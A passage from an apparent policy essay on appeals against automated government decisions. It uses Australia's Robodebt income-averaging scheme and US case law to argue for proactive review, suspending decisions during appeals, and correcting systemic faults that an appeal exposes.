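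In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the mismatches behind the debt notices were often false, because the department divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights before comparing it with what they had declared. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looked as if she had concealed earnings throughout her claim. The department would have sent her a debt notice unless she could show otherwise, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years before.

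The scheme thus put the burden of proof on the people it accused. Anyone who had lost their payslips, moved house or believed the letter was likely to end up with the debt. Some people appealed and won, and from 2017 members of a government tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department kept sending notices to other people until late 2019, when it conceded in a court case that one such debt was unlawful. The government eventually repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

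In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, people who appealed Robodebt decisions usually had excellent evidence, because the income figure for each fortnight was false. Their appeals often succeeded, but the department then treated a fault in its method as a series of unrelated mistakes.

### Corrections that don't depend on who appeals

An agency can review its most serious decisions without waiting for anyone to complain. Suppose the 10,000 wrong refusals in the earlier example are spread evenly among 100,000 refusals, and the agency reviews the 10 per cent that would do the most harm if wrong. It would examine 10,000 files, of which 1,000 are wrong. If its reviewers caught 80 per cent of these, they would correct 800 mistakes, no more than the appeals did, and would read far more files. But they would help the people with the most to lose, whether or not those people were able to argue their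 case.

Eighty per cent is probably optimistic, because reviewers in this scheme would not hear from the claimant. The agency could improve their chances by telephoning her first. It could also review a small random sample of the remaining refusals, as the Medicare inspectors did. That would correct few mistakes directly, but the agency could use the sample to estimate how many it was making, which it can't do from appeals.

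Suspending a decision during an appeal can prevent harm that would otherwise occur before the appeal is decided. A welfare claimant still has to appeal, but she keeps her income while she waits. Bellovin's *Contestability* draws on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. US credit card law similarly bars a bank from trying to collect a disputed amount while it investigates a billing error.

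Suspending a decision during an appeal costs money when the decision was right, and it gives people a reason to appeal just to gain time. Whether suspension is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly stopping a benefit is nine times as bad as wrongly paying it, as in the earlier example, continuing to pay during appeals does less harm as long as more than one appeal in ten is justified. Suspension also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly, because it no longer saves money by delaying. It doesn't help a new applicant, who has no payments to continue, though an agency could pay her provisionally until it decides.

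Appeals may do the most good when a successful one is treated as evidence about other people's cases. This is easier with software than with human decision-makers, because a software fault usually affects everyone with the same facts. In one case in the HHS Office of Inspector General's sample, an insurer's system had wrongly treated a physiotherapy provider as outside its network. When the inspectors asked about the claim, worth $108, the insurer found that the error might have affected 163 others.

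Suppose half of the 10,000 wrong refusals came from a single faulty data feed. If one appeal exposed the fault and the agency corrected every case it had affected, 5,000 people would get the right decision, most of them without appealing. At the same rate as before, individual appeals would correct 400 of the remaining 5,000. The number of uncorrected mistakes would fall from 9,200 to 4,600.

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, and redesign or abandon a system that attracts too many. That is useful, but a low number proves little, because people who don't understand a decision seldom challenge it. Robodebt suggests a stricter duty, under which an agency that lost an appeal would have to find out whether the same fault affected anyone else, correct those cases, and publish the ruling so that others could check. Without such a duty, an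 agency can keep a faulty system by conceding the few appeals it receives.
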